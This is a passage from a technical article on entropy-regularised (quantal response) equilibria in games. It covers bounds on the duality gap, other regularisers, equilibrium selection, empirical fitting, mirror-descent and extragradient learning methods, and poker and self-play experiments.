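The basic bound is 2.5 times too large for two actions but only about a third too large for a million.

A simple game attains the worst case. Suppose one of a player's 1,000 actions has a payoff 0.0542 higher than all the others, whatever the opponent does. At τ = 0.01, the logit formula gives this action probability 0.184. The player misses the extra payoff the rest of the time, and could gain 0.044, or 4.42τ, by always choosing the best action. If both players have such an action, and each player's extra payoff is subtracted from the opponent's payoff, the game is zero-sum and its gap is 0.088. The entropy bonus causes this loss because it keeps some probability on each of the 999 worse actions, and together they get more than the best action.

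*Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization* (Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) proves that τ(log M + log N) is the right order for the worst-case gap in zero-sum games of every size. The proof reduces the worst case to two separate single-player problems. But the worst game changes with the temperature. If τ falls to 0.001 in the example while the bonus stays at 0.0542, the better action is played with probability almost exactly 1 and the gap nearly disappears.

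In any fixed game, as τ falls to zero, the gap divided by τ approaches the sum of H(x) + log x_max over the two players, where x is each player's strategy in the limiting Nash equilibrium. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to τ if that equilibrium mixes actions unevenly, and faster than τ if it is pure.

### The running example

In the running example, with 3 and 1 on the diagonal, the first row earns 4q − 1 more than the second, and the first column costs 4p − 1 more than the second. The QRE conditions are

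log(p/(1 − p)) = (4q − 1)/τ

log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 4p)/τ

Solving them numerically gives:

| τ | Row 1 probability p | Column 1 probability q | Duality gap | Basic bound 2τ log 2 | Bound from the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.261 | 0.293 | 1.386 | 0.557 |
| 0.1 | 0.281 | 0.226 | 0.054 | 0.139 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.0055 | 0.0139 | 0.0056 |

At the two lower temperatures, the gap is almost as large as it can be in any 2 × 2 zero-sum game.

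Near the Nash equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/4, the row player uses the second row three times as often as the first. A player who receives a bonus for randomising will do this only if the second row pays τ log 3 more. The column player must therefore use the first column a little less than a quarter of the time. The row player's payoff difference changes by 4 for each unit of q, the probability of the first column, so the shift is (τ/4) log 3, or 0.275τ. The row player moves by about the same amount in the other direction to keep the column player's strategy uneven.

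The row player could gain τ log 3 in the quarter of rounds in which it uses the first row, and the column player could gain the same. Their combined gain is 0.549τ, which agrees with the last row of the table. At τ = 1 the players are too far from the Nash equilibrium for this approximation to hold. The row player mixes almost evenly and could gain only 0.021, while the column player could gain 0.272.

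### Games with a continuum of actions

A player who chooses a point on a line or in a region of space has infinitely many actions, so a bound of τ log n is useless. The dimension of the action space replaces log n.

With entropy regularisation, the player draws an action with a density proportional to exp(payoff/τ). Suppose the payoff near the best action falls by about cs²/2 at distance s. The density is then close to a normal distribution with variance τ/c in each dimension, and the average loss per dimension is (c/2)(τ/c) = τ/2. This loss doesn't depend on the curvature c, because a sharper peak increases the loss from a given deviation but also keeps the player closer to the peak.

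Nguyen and colleagues prove a result of this form for two-player zero-sum games with smooth payoffs, when the Nash equilibrium uses only isolated actions and each is a proper peak. If the players choose from spaces of dimensions d_x and d_y, the error is

(d_x + d_y)τ/2, plus a term of order τ²

They also show that this rate is tight. When each player chooses a single number and τ = 0.01, the error is about 0.01. If such a game is approximated with 1,000 grid points per player, the bound for finite games is 0.138, so that bound can far overstate the error on fine grids.

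Rougher payoffs give larger errors. If the payoff falls in proportion to s^α instead of s², the same calculation gives an average loss of dτ/α in d dimensions. When payoffs change by at most L times the distance raised to the power α, and the players choose points on a torus (a box whose opposite faces are joined), Nguyen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (d_x + d_y)τ/α. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of order log(L/τ), and they leave open whether the logarithm is necessary.

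### The bias of other regularisers

Players can also add one of the other regularisers to their payoffs. *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting equilibria exist under mild conditions, even if each player has a different smooth regulariser.

The proof of the τ log n bound works for any regulariser R with a finite range. It gives

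gain ≤ τ(largest value of R − smallest value of R)

Half the squared Euclidean norm ranges from 1/(2n) at the uniform strategy over n actions to 1/2 at a pure strategy. The gain from deviating is therefore at most (τ/2)(1 − 1/n), which is below τ/2 for any n. For Tsallis entropy with β = 1/2, the bound is 2τ(√n − 1).

The log barrier is infinite at the edge of the simplex, so its bound comes from the first-order condition for a maximum instead. Each payoff satisfies uᵢ = λ − τ/xᵢ, where λ is the same for every action. The player's average payoff is therefore λ − nτ, and no action pays more than λ − τ, so the player can gain at most (n − 1)τ by switching strategy.

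In the running example the four regularisers give these gaps:

| Regulariser | Bound on one player's gain | Gap at τ = 0.1 | τ with the same curvature as entropy at 0.1 | Gap at that τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean norm | (τ/2)(1 − 1/n) | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| Tsallis entropy, β = 1/2 | 2τ(√n − 1) | 0.042 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Entropy | τ log n | 0.054 | 0.1 | 0.054 |
| Log barrier | (n − 1)τ | 0.122 | 0.05 | 0.065 |

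At τ = 0.1 the Euclidean norm appears about five times as accurate as the log barrier, mostly because the two regularisers are scaled differently. At the even mix of two actions, the curvature θ″ is 1 for the Euclidean norm and 4 for the log barrier, so the same τ pulls the players towards the even mix four times as hard under the barrier. The last two columns use temperatures adjusted to make the pull near the even mix equal, and the gaps then differ by only 30%.

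With many actions, matching the regularisers' curvature can reverse their ranking. For 1,000 actions and τ = 0.01, a player can gain at most 0.005 by deviating under the Euclidean norm, 0.069 under entropy, 0.61 under Tsallis entropy and 10 under the log barrier. If τ is instead set separately for each regulariser, so that all four have the same curvature at the uniform distribution as entropy does at τ = 0.01, the bounds are 5 for the Euclidean norm, 0.069 for entropy, 0.039 for Tsallis entropy and 0.01 for the log barrier.

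Matching curvature at the uniform distribution is somewhat arbitrary, because the players may end up far from it. A better comparison would choose each regulariser's temperature according to its purpose, for instance so that learning converges equally fast with all of them, and then compare the gaps. We cannot tell from the bounds alone which regulariser would have the smallest gap.

### Close in payoff, far in strategy

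All these bounds concern payoffs, and the payoff gap can be small even when the strategies are far from Nash equilibrium. For example, dividing every payoff in the running example by 100 leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged, but the QRE strategies at τ = 0.01 are then the same as those of the original game at τ = 1. The row player uses the first row with probability 0.511 instead of 0.25, although the gap is only 0.003.

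Bland and Turocy (2024) state in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that multiplying all payoffs by any positive constant produces the same set of QRE strategies at rescaled values of the precision parameter, 1/τ. The temperature τ therefore has the same units as the payoffs, and a value such as 0.01 is low or high only relative to the game's payoff differences. The QRE in the rescaled game is a poor guide to Nash play for an observer who wants to know what the players will do, but it is good enough for a player who only wants to avoid losses.

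The regularisers differ most when the Nash equilibrium is pure and strict, meaning that each player's equilibrium action is better than every alternative by at least a margin Δ. Under entropy, the ratio of a worse action's probability to the best action's is exp(−d/τ), where d is the difference in their payoffs and τ is the temperature. The best action's probability is at most 1, so the worse action's probability is at most exp(−d/τ), which shrinks exponentially as 1/τ grows.

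Under the Euclidean norm, worse actions can have probability zero. The marginal penalty for raising an action's probability is at most τ for the best action and zero for an unused one, so the player gives the best action probability 1 if its payoff is at least τ higher than any other action's. When τ is at most Δ, the strict Nash equilibrium is therefore also an exact equilibrium of the regularised game.

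The next table gives the probability of the worse of two actions when the payoff difference is 1:

| Regulariser | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean norm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.27 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Tsallis entropy, β = 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| Log barrier | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

For small τ, the probability of playing a worse action falls roughly as (τ/Δ)² under Tsallis entropy and as τ/Δ under the log barrier. A player who uses the barrier therefore loses expected payoff of order τ even when the equilibrium is pure. Here Δ is the payoff difference against the opponents' actual strategies. Near a strict equilibrium the opponents make few mistakes, so Δ is close to its value at the equilibrium.

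The Euclidean advantage does not extend to mixed equilibria. In the running example, under all four regularisers, each player must make the other's actions differ in payoff by an amount of order τ.

### Which Nash equilibrium the QRE approaches

A zero-sum game has exactly one QRE at every positive temperature, because the entropy terms make each player's problem strictly concave. Ma's proof also covers networks of many players whose payoffs sum to zero. The game can still have many Nash equilibria, so lowering the temperature selects among them.

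In the two-player case, a short argument identifies the one selected. Let (x, y) be the QRE and (x*, y*) any Nash equilibrium. Neither player can improve its regularised payoff by switching to its Nash strategy. Adding these two conditions gives

x*ᵀAy − xᵀAy* ≤ τ(H(x) + H(y) − H(x*) − H(y*))

The left side is never negative, because x* yields at least the value of the game against any opposing strategy, and y* limits the opponent's payoff to at most that value. The QRE therefore has at least as much total entropy as every Nash equilibrium. As τ falls to zero, the QRE approaches the Nash equilibrium with the highest total entropy.

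Suppose the running game has a second copy of the first row. The row player can divide the probability of 1/4 between the two copies in any way and still be at a Nash equilibrium, but the QRE approaches the even split of 1/8 each. By the same argument, the other regularisers with finite range select the equilibrium with the smallest total value of R.

General games can have several QREs at the same temperature. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

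| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed one in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4. At any QRE the two players use the same probability p of hunting stag, which satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = (4p − 3)/τ

| τ | QRE probabilities of hunting stag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
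| 0.3 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000003, 0.829, 0.992 |

Below a temperature of about 0.279, there are three QREs, one near each Nash equilibrium. Above it, only the one near hare remains. The payoff bounds apply to all three. At τ = 0.2, neither player can gain more than 0.056 by deviating from any of them. The bounds do not help predict which of the three the players will reach.

Every game has a single QRE when the temperature is high enough, because the bonus for randomising outweighs the way the players' choices reinforce each other. Hussain and colleagues give sufficient conditions for this, which a two-player game meets when τ exceeds the largest change in any action's payoff that the opponent can cause. In the stag hunt, that means τ above 4, about 14 times the temperature at which the extra QREs disappear. The QRE at such a temperature is of little use as an approximation to Nash, because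 the basic bound allows each player to gain up to 2.8 by changing strategy, in a game whose highest payoff is 4.

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) proved that QREs approach Nash equilibria as the temperature falls, but there are some Nash equilibria that they never approach. Suppose two players each receive 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing alone. But A is never worse than B, so at every QRE each player chooses A at least half the time, and no sequence of QREs approaches the equilibrium where both choose B.

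They also showed that in almost all games, the QRE leads to a unique Nash equilibrium when followed from very high temperatures, where play is uniform, down to zero. This path is called the principal branch. Bland and Turocy explain that the number of QREs at a given temperature is almost always odd, and that each additional branch joins two Nash equilibria. Such a branch rises from one equilibrium to a maximum temperature, then turns back towards the other. In the stag hunt, the additional branch joins the stag equilibrium to the mixed one and turns at a temperature of 0.279, where p is about 0.925.

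The principal branch in the stag hunt starts at an even mix and leads to hare, although both players would earn more from stag. Against an opponent who chooses evenly, stag pays 2 and hare pays 3, so both players shift towards hare as the temperature falls, and each shift makes stag less attractive to the other. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant because, in a symmetric game like this one, hare is the better choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, proved that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in 2 × 2 games under a monotonicity condition. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which equilibrium the logit branch selects in 2 × 2 coordination games generally.

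*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations* finds that games with a unique Nash equilibrium, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, can have several logit QREs at intermediate temperatures. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0.99. Defecting always earns more, but only 0.01 more against a defector. At τ = 0.05 there are three QREs. In one, both players defect with probability 0.90. In the other two, one player defects almost always, so the other gains almost nothing by defecting and does so with probability only 0.55. At very high and very low temperatures there is only one QRE.

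Even the principal branch can turn back on itself, so staying on it may require raising the temperature for a while, as Gemp, Savani and colleagues point out in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*. At such a turn, a player who only ever lowers the temperature would have to jump to a different QRE.

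## Should the regularised equilibrium be the goal or a way to Nash?

Economists who study how people play often want the QRE itself, because people make mistakes and the QRE predicts which ones. They estimate the temperature as a property of the players. Programmers who solve games use the same equations, but they usually want a Nash equilibrium and accept the QRE's bias because the QRE is easier to compute. They treat the temperature as a source of error to be removed.

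### A model of how people choose

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed the QRE as a statistical model in which players favour better actions, make errors, and expect the others to do the same. They fitted it to laboratory data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the temperature that makes the observed choices most probable. One of their examples, with which *Doing statistical game theory* begins, is an experiment by Ochs from 1995 on an asymmetric form of matching pennies. In McKelvey and Palfrey's units, with the row player's payoff first, the game is:

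| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1.114, 0 | 0, 1.114 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1.114 | 0.279, 0 |

At the Nash equilibrium the row player mixes evenly, because only an even mix leaves the column player indifferent. The column player uses the first column a fifth of the time. Over 128 choices on each side, the subjects did something else:

| | Row 1 | Column 1 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
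| Observed frequencies | 0.527 | 0.366 | −172.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.2 | −182.2 |
| Both players mix evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | −177.4 |
| Best-fitting QRE, τ = 0.54 | 0.616 | 0.383 | −174.8 |

The Nash equilibrium fits the data worse than even mixing does. The QRE predicts the column players' choices well but overpredicts how often the row players choose the row with the large payoff. The QRE fits better partly because Nash play and even mixing are the QREs at zero and infinite temperature, so the best-fitting temperature cannot do worse than either. Still, with this one extra parameter, the QRE makes the data about 1,700 times as probable as Nash does and 15 times as probable as even mixing does.

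Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found systematic departures from Nash in various such games. They added risk aversion to the QRE and report that the combined model explains the data very well. Their estimates of risk aversion were stable across games and close to estimates from auctions and lottery choices, so the extra parameter is less likely to be only absorbing errors in the model.

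A good fit may mean little if the model could have fitted any data. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the general QRE, which leaves the distribution of errors open, can rationalise any behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. The logit form with a single temperature is easier to refute, because in Ochs's game it allows only the frequency pairs on a curve. The evidence therefore supports the logit QRE as a description of these subjects more than the general idea of noisy equilibrium.

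The logit form also lets an observer infer payoffs from behaviour. At a Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same expected payoff, so an observer can learn little about that player's payoffs from how often each action is played. At a logit QRE, the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their expected payoffs divided by τ. In the running example at τ = 0.1, the row player's log-ratio is log(0.281/0.719), or −0.94, so the first row's expected payoff is 0.94τ, or 0.094, lower than the second's.

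The observer cannot tell high stakes and careless players from low stakes and careful players. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) remove this ambiguity in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* by assuming that the overall size of the payoff parameters is known. If play also varies enough, they recover the payoffs and temperature of a zero-sum game, with errors that shrink as 1/√N for N observations. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative payoffs are still right.

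### Why the regularised game is easier

For someone who wants a Nash equilibrium, the appeal of the QRE is computational. Write z = (x, y) for both players' strategies, and stack the two gradients of what each player is trying to reduce:

G(z) = (−Ay + τ∇R(x), Aᵀx + τ∇R(y))

At an equilibrium z, no change helps either player, so ⟨G(z), z′ − z⟩ ≥ 0 for every other pair z′. For any two pairs, the payoff terms cancel because one player gains what the other loses, and only the regulariser is left:

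⟨G(z) − G(z′), z − z′⟩ = τ⟨∇R(z) − ∇R(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ τ‖z − z′‖²

With entropy, ‖z − z′‖² is the sum over both players of the squared total absolute change in probabilities. The inequality is called strong monotonicity. If z and z′ were both equilibria, adding their equilibrium conditions would make the left side zero or negative, so z and z′ must be the same. In the original game, τ and the left side are both zero, which is why learners circle the equilibrium. A positive temperature τ also pulls them toward it.

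### The magnetic mirror descent update

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), from Sokota and colleagues, uses this pull directly. Each player maximises

⟨uₜ, x⟩ − τ KL(x, ρ) − (1/η) KL(x, xₜ)

where ρ is the magnet. Setting the derivative for action i to zero, with a multiplier λ for the sum constraint, gives

uₜ,ᵢ − τ(log xᵢ − log ρᵢ + 1) − (1/η)(log xᵢ − log xₜ,ᵢ + 1) = λ

Multiplying by η and collecting the terms in log xᵢ gives

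(1 + ητ) log xᵢ = log xₜ,ᵢ + ητ log ρᵢ + ηuₜ,ᵢ + a constant

The constant is the same for every action, so it disappears when the player divides by the sum:

xₜ₊₁,ᵢ ∝ [xₜ,ᵢ · ρᵢ^(ητ) · exp(ηuₜ,ᵢ)]^(1/(1+ητ))

The entropy update therefore still has a closed form and needs hardly more computation than MWU. If the magnet ρ is uniform, its factor disappears.

The exponent makes the player forget. Let c = 1/(1 + ητ). Each round multiplies the logarithms of the old probabilities by c, so after a uniform start

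log xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = η(c·uₜ,ᵢ + c²·uₜ₋₁,ᵢ + c³·uₜ₋₂,ᵢ + …) + a constant

With η = τ = 0.1, the weight on a payoff halves about every 70 rounds. Over a long run the weights η(c + c² + …) add up to 1/τ, so if payoffs settle at u, the strategy settles at the logit response, xᵢ ∝ exp(uᵢ/τ). This sum also limits the log-ratio of any two actions' probabilities, which can't exceed 10 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1. In the game where optimistic MWU fails, the log-ratio reached about 50.

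Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Entropy-driven dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, had found the same equivalence in continuous time. Adding an entropy term to the dynamics amounts to discounting past payoffs exponentially and then making a quantal choice, and the temperature sets the discount rate. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, describe this kind of regularised update as a log-linear interpolation. On a log scale, the player moves a fraction 1 − c of the way from the current strategy to the regularised best response each round, which is about 1% with the numbers above.

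### How fast the players arrive

Sokota and colleagues prove that, if the step size is at most τ/L², the distance to the QRE z* shrinks by a constant factor each round:

KL(z*, zₜ₊₁) ≤ (1/(1 + ητ))ᵗ · KL(z*, z₁)

Here L is the largest absolute entry of the payoff matrix. Finite steps push the players outward by an amount proportional to η²L², as they do under plain MWU, and the regulariser pulls them inward by an amount proportional to ητ. The limit on η is there to keep the pull larger than the push, which is guaranteed when η is below τ/L².

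This limit can be very conservative. In the running example at τ = 0.1, the theorem allows a step of 0.011, while a linear approximation near the QRE shows that steps up to about 0.36 are stable there. At η = 0.1, MMD reduces the KL distance to the QRE by a factor of e about every 70 rounds. Optimistic MWU without regularisation needs about 180 rounds for the same factor, but it approaches the exact Nash equilibrium, while the QRE has a duality gap of 0.054.

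Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, had already obtained a linear rate with larger steps. They started from an ideal update in which each player responds to the opponent's next strategy instead of the current one. With η = 1/τ this would reach the QRE in a single step, but nobody can carry it out without knowing the next strategy. Their two methods predict it:

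- In the predictive update (PU), both players compute a trial step, evaluate payoffs at the trial strategies, and then take the real step from where they started. This needs two payoff evaluations per round.
- Regularised OMWU computes the trial step from the payoffs at the previous trial, so it needs only one new evaluation.

PU and regularised OMWU both shrink the KL distance by a factor of 1 − ητ per round. PU allows step sizes η up to 1/(τ + 2L), and regularised OMWU allows up to 1/(4L) when τ is no larger than L. These limits stay roughly constant as τ falls, whereas MMD's limit falls with τ.

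### The price of a small duality gap

A player who wants a Nash equilibrium must make the temperature low, and low temperatures slow every one of these methods. Suppose both players have n actions and want a duality gap of ε. The gap at the QRE is at most 2τ log n, so τ = ε/(4 log n) uses up half of the allowance. The other half covers the remaining distance to the QRE. Moving away from the QRE raises the gap by at most L times the total change in the probabilities, and that change is at most 2√K, where K is the KL distance from the QRE. The players must therefore bring K below ε²/(16L²). From a uniform start K is at most 2 log n, so it has to shrink by a factor whose logarithm is

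Λ = log(32L² log n / ε²)

Dividing Λ by ητ at the largest permitted step gives the number of rounds. For n = 1,000, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, τ is 0.00036 and Λ is 14.6:

| Method | Rounds, approximately | Rounds in the example | Payoff evaluations per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 16L²(log n)²Λ/ε² | 112 million | 112 million |
| PU | 8L(log n)Λ/ε | 81,000 | 161,000 |
| Regularised OMWU | 16L(log n)Λ/ε | 161,000 | 161,000 |

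PU's larger steps exactly pay for its second evaluation. MMD's guarantee is almost 700 times worse than theirs, entirely because of its step limit.

Averaging the strategies of unregularised optimistic MWU has a much better guarantee, a gap of 0.01 within about 2,800 rounds. The worst-case bounds therefore give a player who can store and average strategies no reason to regularise the payoffs. Regularisation is worth considering when averaging is impractical. Unlike the known linear rates for unregularised optimistic MWU, the bounds of Cen and colleagues do not require a unique Nash equilibrium or deteriorate when an equilibrium probability is tiny.

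Regularised OMWU also limits a player's regret against any opponent, even an uncooperative one. Cen and colleagues show that if the steps shrink as 1/t, regret in the regularised game is at most of order log T. If the player sets τ to about √((log T)/T), regret in the original game is at most of order √(T log T), which is slightly worse than MWU's bound.

### Lowering the temperature or moving the magnet

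The players can start with a high temperature τ and halve it in stages. Each halving doubles the rounds needed by the extragradient methods and quadruples those needed by MMD, so all the earlier stages together take fewer rounds than the last one. The players then don't need to choose a final accuracy in advance. The fixed-temperature theorem covers each stage of a matrix game with exact payoffs, even if the players restart from the uniform strategy every time. But practical versions change the temperature continuously and learn from samples. Holeček and Lisý know of no convergence results for MMD when the regularisation shrinks or the magnet changes.

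Moving the magnet removes the bias without lowering the temperature. If the magnet were already at a Nash equilibrium, the penalty and its slope would be zero there, and the players would have no reason to leave. They can approach this situation by solving the regularised game, placing the magnet at the solution, and repeating. Let z₀ be the magnet, z₁ the solution of the regularised game and z* a Nash equilibrium. Since z₁ is optimal for both players,

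(x₁ᵀAy* − x*ᵀAy₁) + τ⟨∇R(z₁) − ∇R(z₀), z* − z₁⟩ ≥ 0

The first bracket is never positive, because x* guarantees at least the value of the game and y* concedes at most the value. The second term must therefore be at least zero, and expanding it in Bregman divergences gives

D(z*, z₁) ≤ D(z*, z₀) − D(z₁, z₀)

At any fixed temperature, every move of the magnet brings it closer to the Nash equilibrium. In the running example at τ = 1, the magnet's KL distance from the equilibrium is 0.262 at the even mix and falls to 0.142, 0.091 and 0.061 over the next three moves. Stopping at the QRE for this temperature would leave the distance at 0.142.

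Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), a method for large games, follows this plan by changing the rewards and periodically updating its reference strategy. The disadvantage is that the programmer must decide how strongly to regularise and how often to update the reference.

### Regularising only one player

Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, remove the bias by adding a squared Euclidean penalty to only one player's payoffs. Against an opponent who best responds, the row player of the running example earns min(3p, 1 − p) by playing the first row with probability p. This function rises with slope 3 to a sharp peak at the equilibrium, p = 1/4, then falls with slope −1. Subtracting the penalty (τ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²) favours more even mixing, but it adds only τ/2 to the slope at p = 1/4. The peak therefore does not move until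 τ exceeds 2, and up to that point the row player's strategy is exactly the Nash strategy.

When both players have a penalty, the opponent's response is smooth and the sharp peak disappears, so even a weak penalty moves the solution.

Abe and colleagues prove that if only one player is regularised, and the penalty is below a threshold that depends on the game, that player's strategy is exactly a Nash equilibrium strategy. This holds in every bilinear game on polytopes, including card games in sequence form. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs up to 3, the threshold was 2.5. With a penalty strength of 1.5, regularising one player led to the exact solution, regularising both led to a point far from it, and plain gradient steps cycled.

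The method converges at a linear rate, and a variant keeps this rate without knowing the threshold. The constants depend on the game, so convergence can still be slow. The other player's strategy is biased. In the running example at τ = 1, the column player uses the first column with probability 1/8 instead of 1/4. Finding both strategies requires a second run with the roles reversed.

Entropy would also leave the row player's strategy exact in the running example, for τ up to about 0.91. But when the Nash strategy gives some actions zero probability, entropy moves the strategy away from it, because entropy's slope is infinite at zero probability and the peak's slopes are finite. The Euclidean norm is therefore the better regulariser for keeping the strategy exact.

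### Dynamics without a regulariser

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, avoid regularisation altogether with the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics, an old model from evolutionary game theory. Let gᵢ be the payoff of action i minus the player's current average payoff, and let [g]₊ mean g if it is positive and zero otherwise. Then

ẋᵢ = [gᵢ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [gⱼ]₊

Probability flows to the actions that currently do better than average, including those the player hardly uses, and every action loses probability in proportion to its share. The player responds only to current payoffs, so past payoff advantages don't accumulate. In zero-sum games, the quantity Γ = ½ Σᵢ [gᵢ]₊² always falls until play reaches equilibrium.

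With exact payoffs and suitably decreasing steps, Zhang and Stella prove that Γ shrinks as t^(−2/3). Since Γ is quadratic in the gains from deviating, those gains shrink only as t^(−1/3), and reducing them tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. The extragradient methods have much faster guarantees.

Noisy payoffs introduce bias again, but of a different kind. Random errors that raise an action's apparent payoff count in full, while those that lower it below average count as zero, so on average the noise makes actions look more attractive than they are. Zhang and Stella's bound on Γ therefore levels off at a value proportional to the standard deviation of the noise.

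In their experiments on biased rock-paper-scissors and on Kuhn and Leduc poker, BNN usually improved faster at first, but the regularised methods sometimes ended with a smaller gap. When the payoffs changed during the run, BNN recovered better, while the regularised methods were sensitive to their extra settings.

### Poker solvers and deep self-play

The 2022 experiments with MMD tested two ways of removing the bias on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small version of Dark Hex. One version lowered the temperature and step size, and the other let the magnet trail behind the current strategy. The last iterates of both did about as well as CFR or better, but CFR+ did best. In Leduc, MMD needed fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.08, while an earlier method that added regularisation to FTRL had taken 200,000.

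These runs updated the policy at each decision point separately, using the value of each action there. The convergence theorem covers the sequence form with dilated entropy, not this version. With constant settings, the separate updates converged in practice to an agent QRE, which treats each decision point as a separate player making a quantal response. An agent QRE generally differs from the QRE over complete plans.

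Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks by self-play on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3 × 3 Dark Hex. MMD was much harder to exploit than neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update moves the policy. The comparison had two weaknesses. The games were too large for them to compute exploitability exactly, so they trained another network to look for ways to exploit the policies. They also tuned MMD's temperature and step size but left the other methods on default settings.

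Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, fixed both problems. They wrote code to calculate exact exploitability in five games with millions of decision points, and did 7,000 training runs across 350 settings. NFSP, R-NaD and two other specialised methods did not outperform MMD, PPO and a relative of PPO. Since PPO was also strong once tuned, MMD's formula was probably not the reason for its 2022 results. PPO already has an entropy bonus and a limit on each update, and they suggest that earlier researchers gave it too little entropy because they copied settings from single-player problems.

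Later work builds on this result. *EMAgnet* (2026) replaces the uniform magnet with a running average of the network's parameters. This average differs from the average strategy, but a magnet only has to follow recent play. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) applies the MMD objective to continuous actions by using it to choose among a few learned Gaussians. Holeček and Lisý keep the magnet fixed and uniform, so the bias remains.

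The entropy bias may matter little at this scale. A network trained on millions of decision points makes its own errors, and removing the last 0.01 of bias is pointless if those errors are larger. But a fixed temperature is a handicap in small games that fit in a table, where CFR+ can reach very small gaps.

### Games that are not zero-sum

In general games, the payoff terms in the monotonicity argument no longer cancel and can be negative, in which case the temperature τ must be high enough to outweigh them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* that regularised MWU converges linearly to a QRE in any game with payoffs between 0 and 1 if τ exceeds twice the total number of actions of all players.

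In the smallest case, two players with two actions each, this means τ above 8. The τ log n bound then allows a gain of 5.5 from deviating, although nobody can gain more than 1 in such a game. Larger games need higher temperatures, so whenever the theorem applies, the bound exceeds the largest possible gain. The equilibrium is also almost uninformative, because at τ = 8 a payoff advantage of 1 raises an action's probability only from 0.5 to 0.53. Players could get about as close to it without learning, by choosing each action with equal probability.

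The theorem requires a temperature of at least eight times the largest payoff. Sun and colleagues treat the temperature as given, not as a way to approximate Nash, so this requirement would be no objection if real players were that noisy. But Ochs's subjects were much less noisy, with a fitted temperature of about half the largest payoff.

The requirement is probably much stricter than necessary. In a random game with three players who had 3, 4 and 5 actions, Sun and colleagues found that a temperature of about 0.1 was enough, although their theorem requires 24. At 0.1, the bound on any player's gain is 0.16, which is informative. The uniqueness condition of Hussain and colleagues is also milder, since a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 meets it at any τ above 1. At τ = 1, the sharper bound, τW((n − 1)/e), limits a player's gain to 0.46 with three actions. With ten actions the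 bound is 1.10, which is uninformative because no player in such a game can gain more than 1.

*Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) allows other regularisers in general games, but it too proves convergence only under assumptions that ensure a single equilibrium. Convergence is easier to prove in potential games, in which one function tracks every player's incentives. Coucheney and colleagues prove that learning in these games can converge to QREs close to strict Nash equilibria at low temperatures, even if players' observations are noisy and they update at different times.

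Probably no temperature schedule reaches a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. Chen and Zhang note that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, so a fast method would also solve a large class of problems that researchers believe to be hard.
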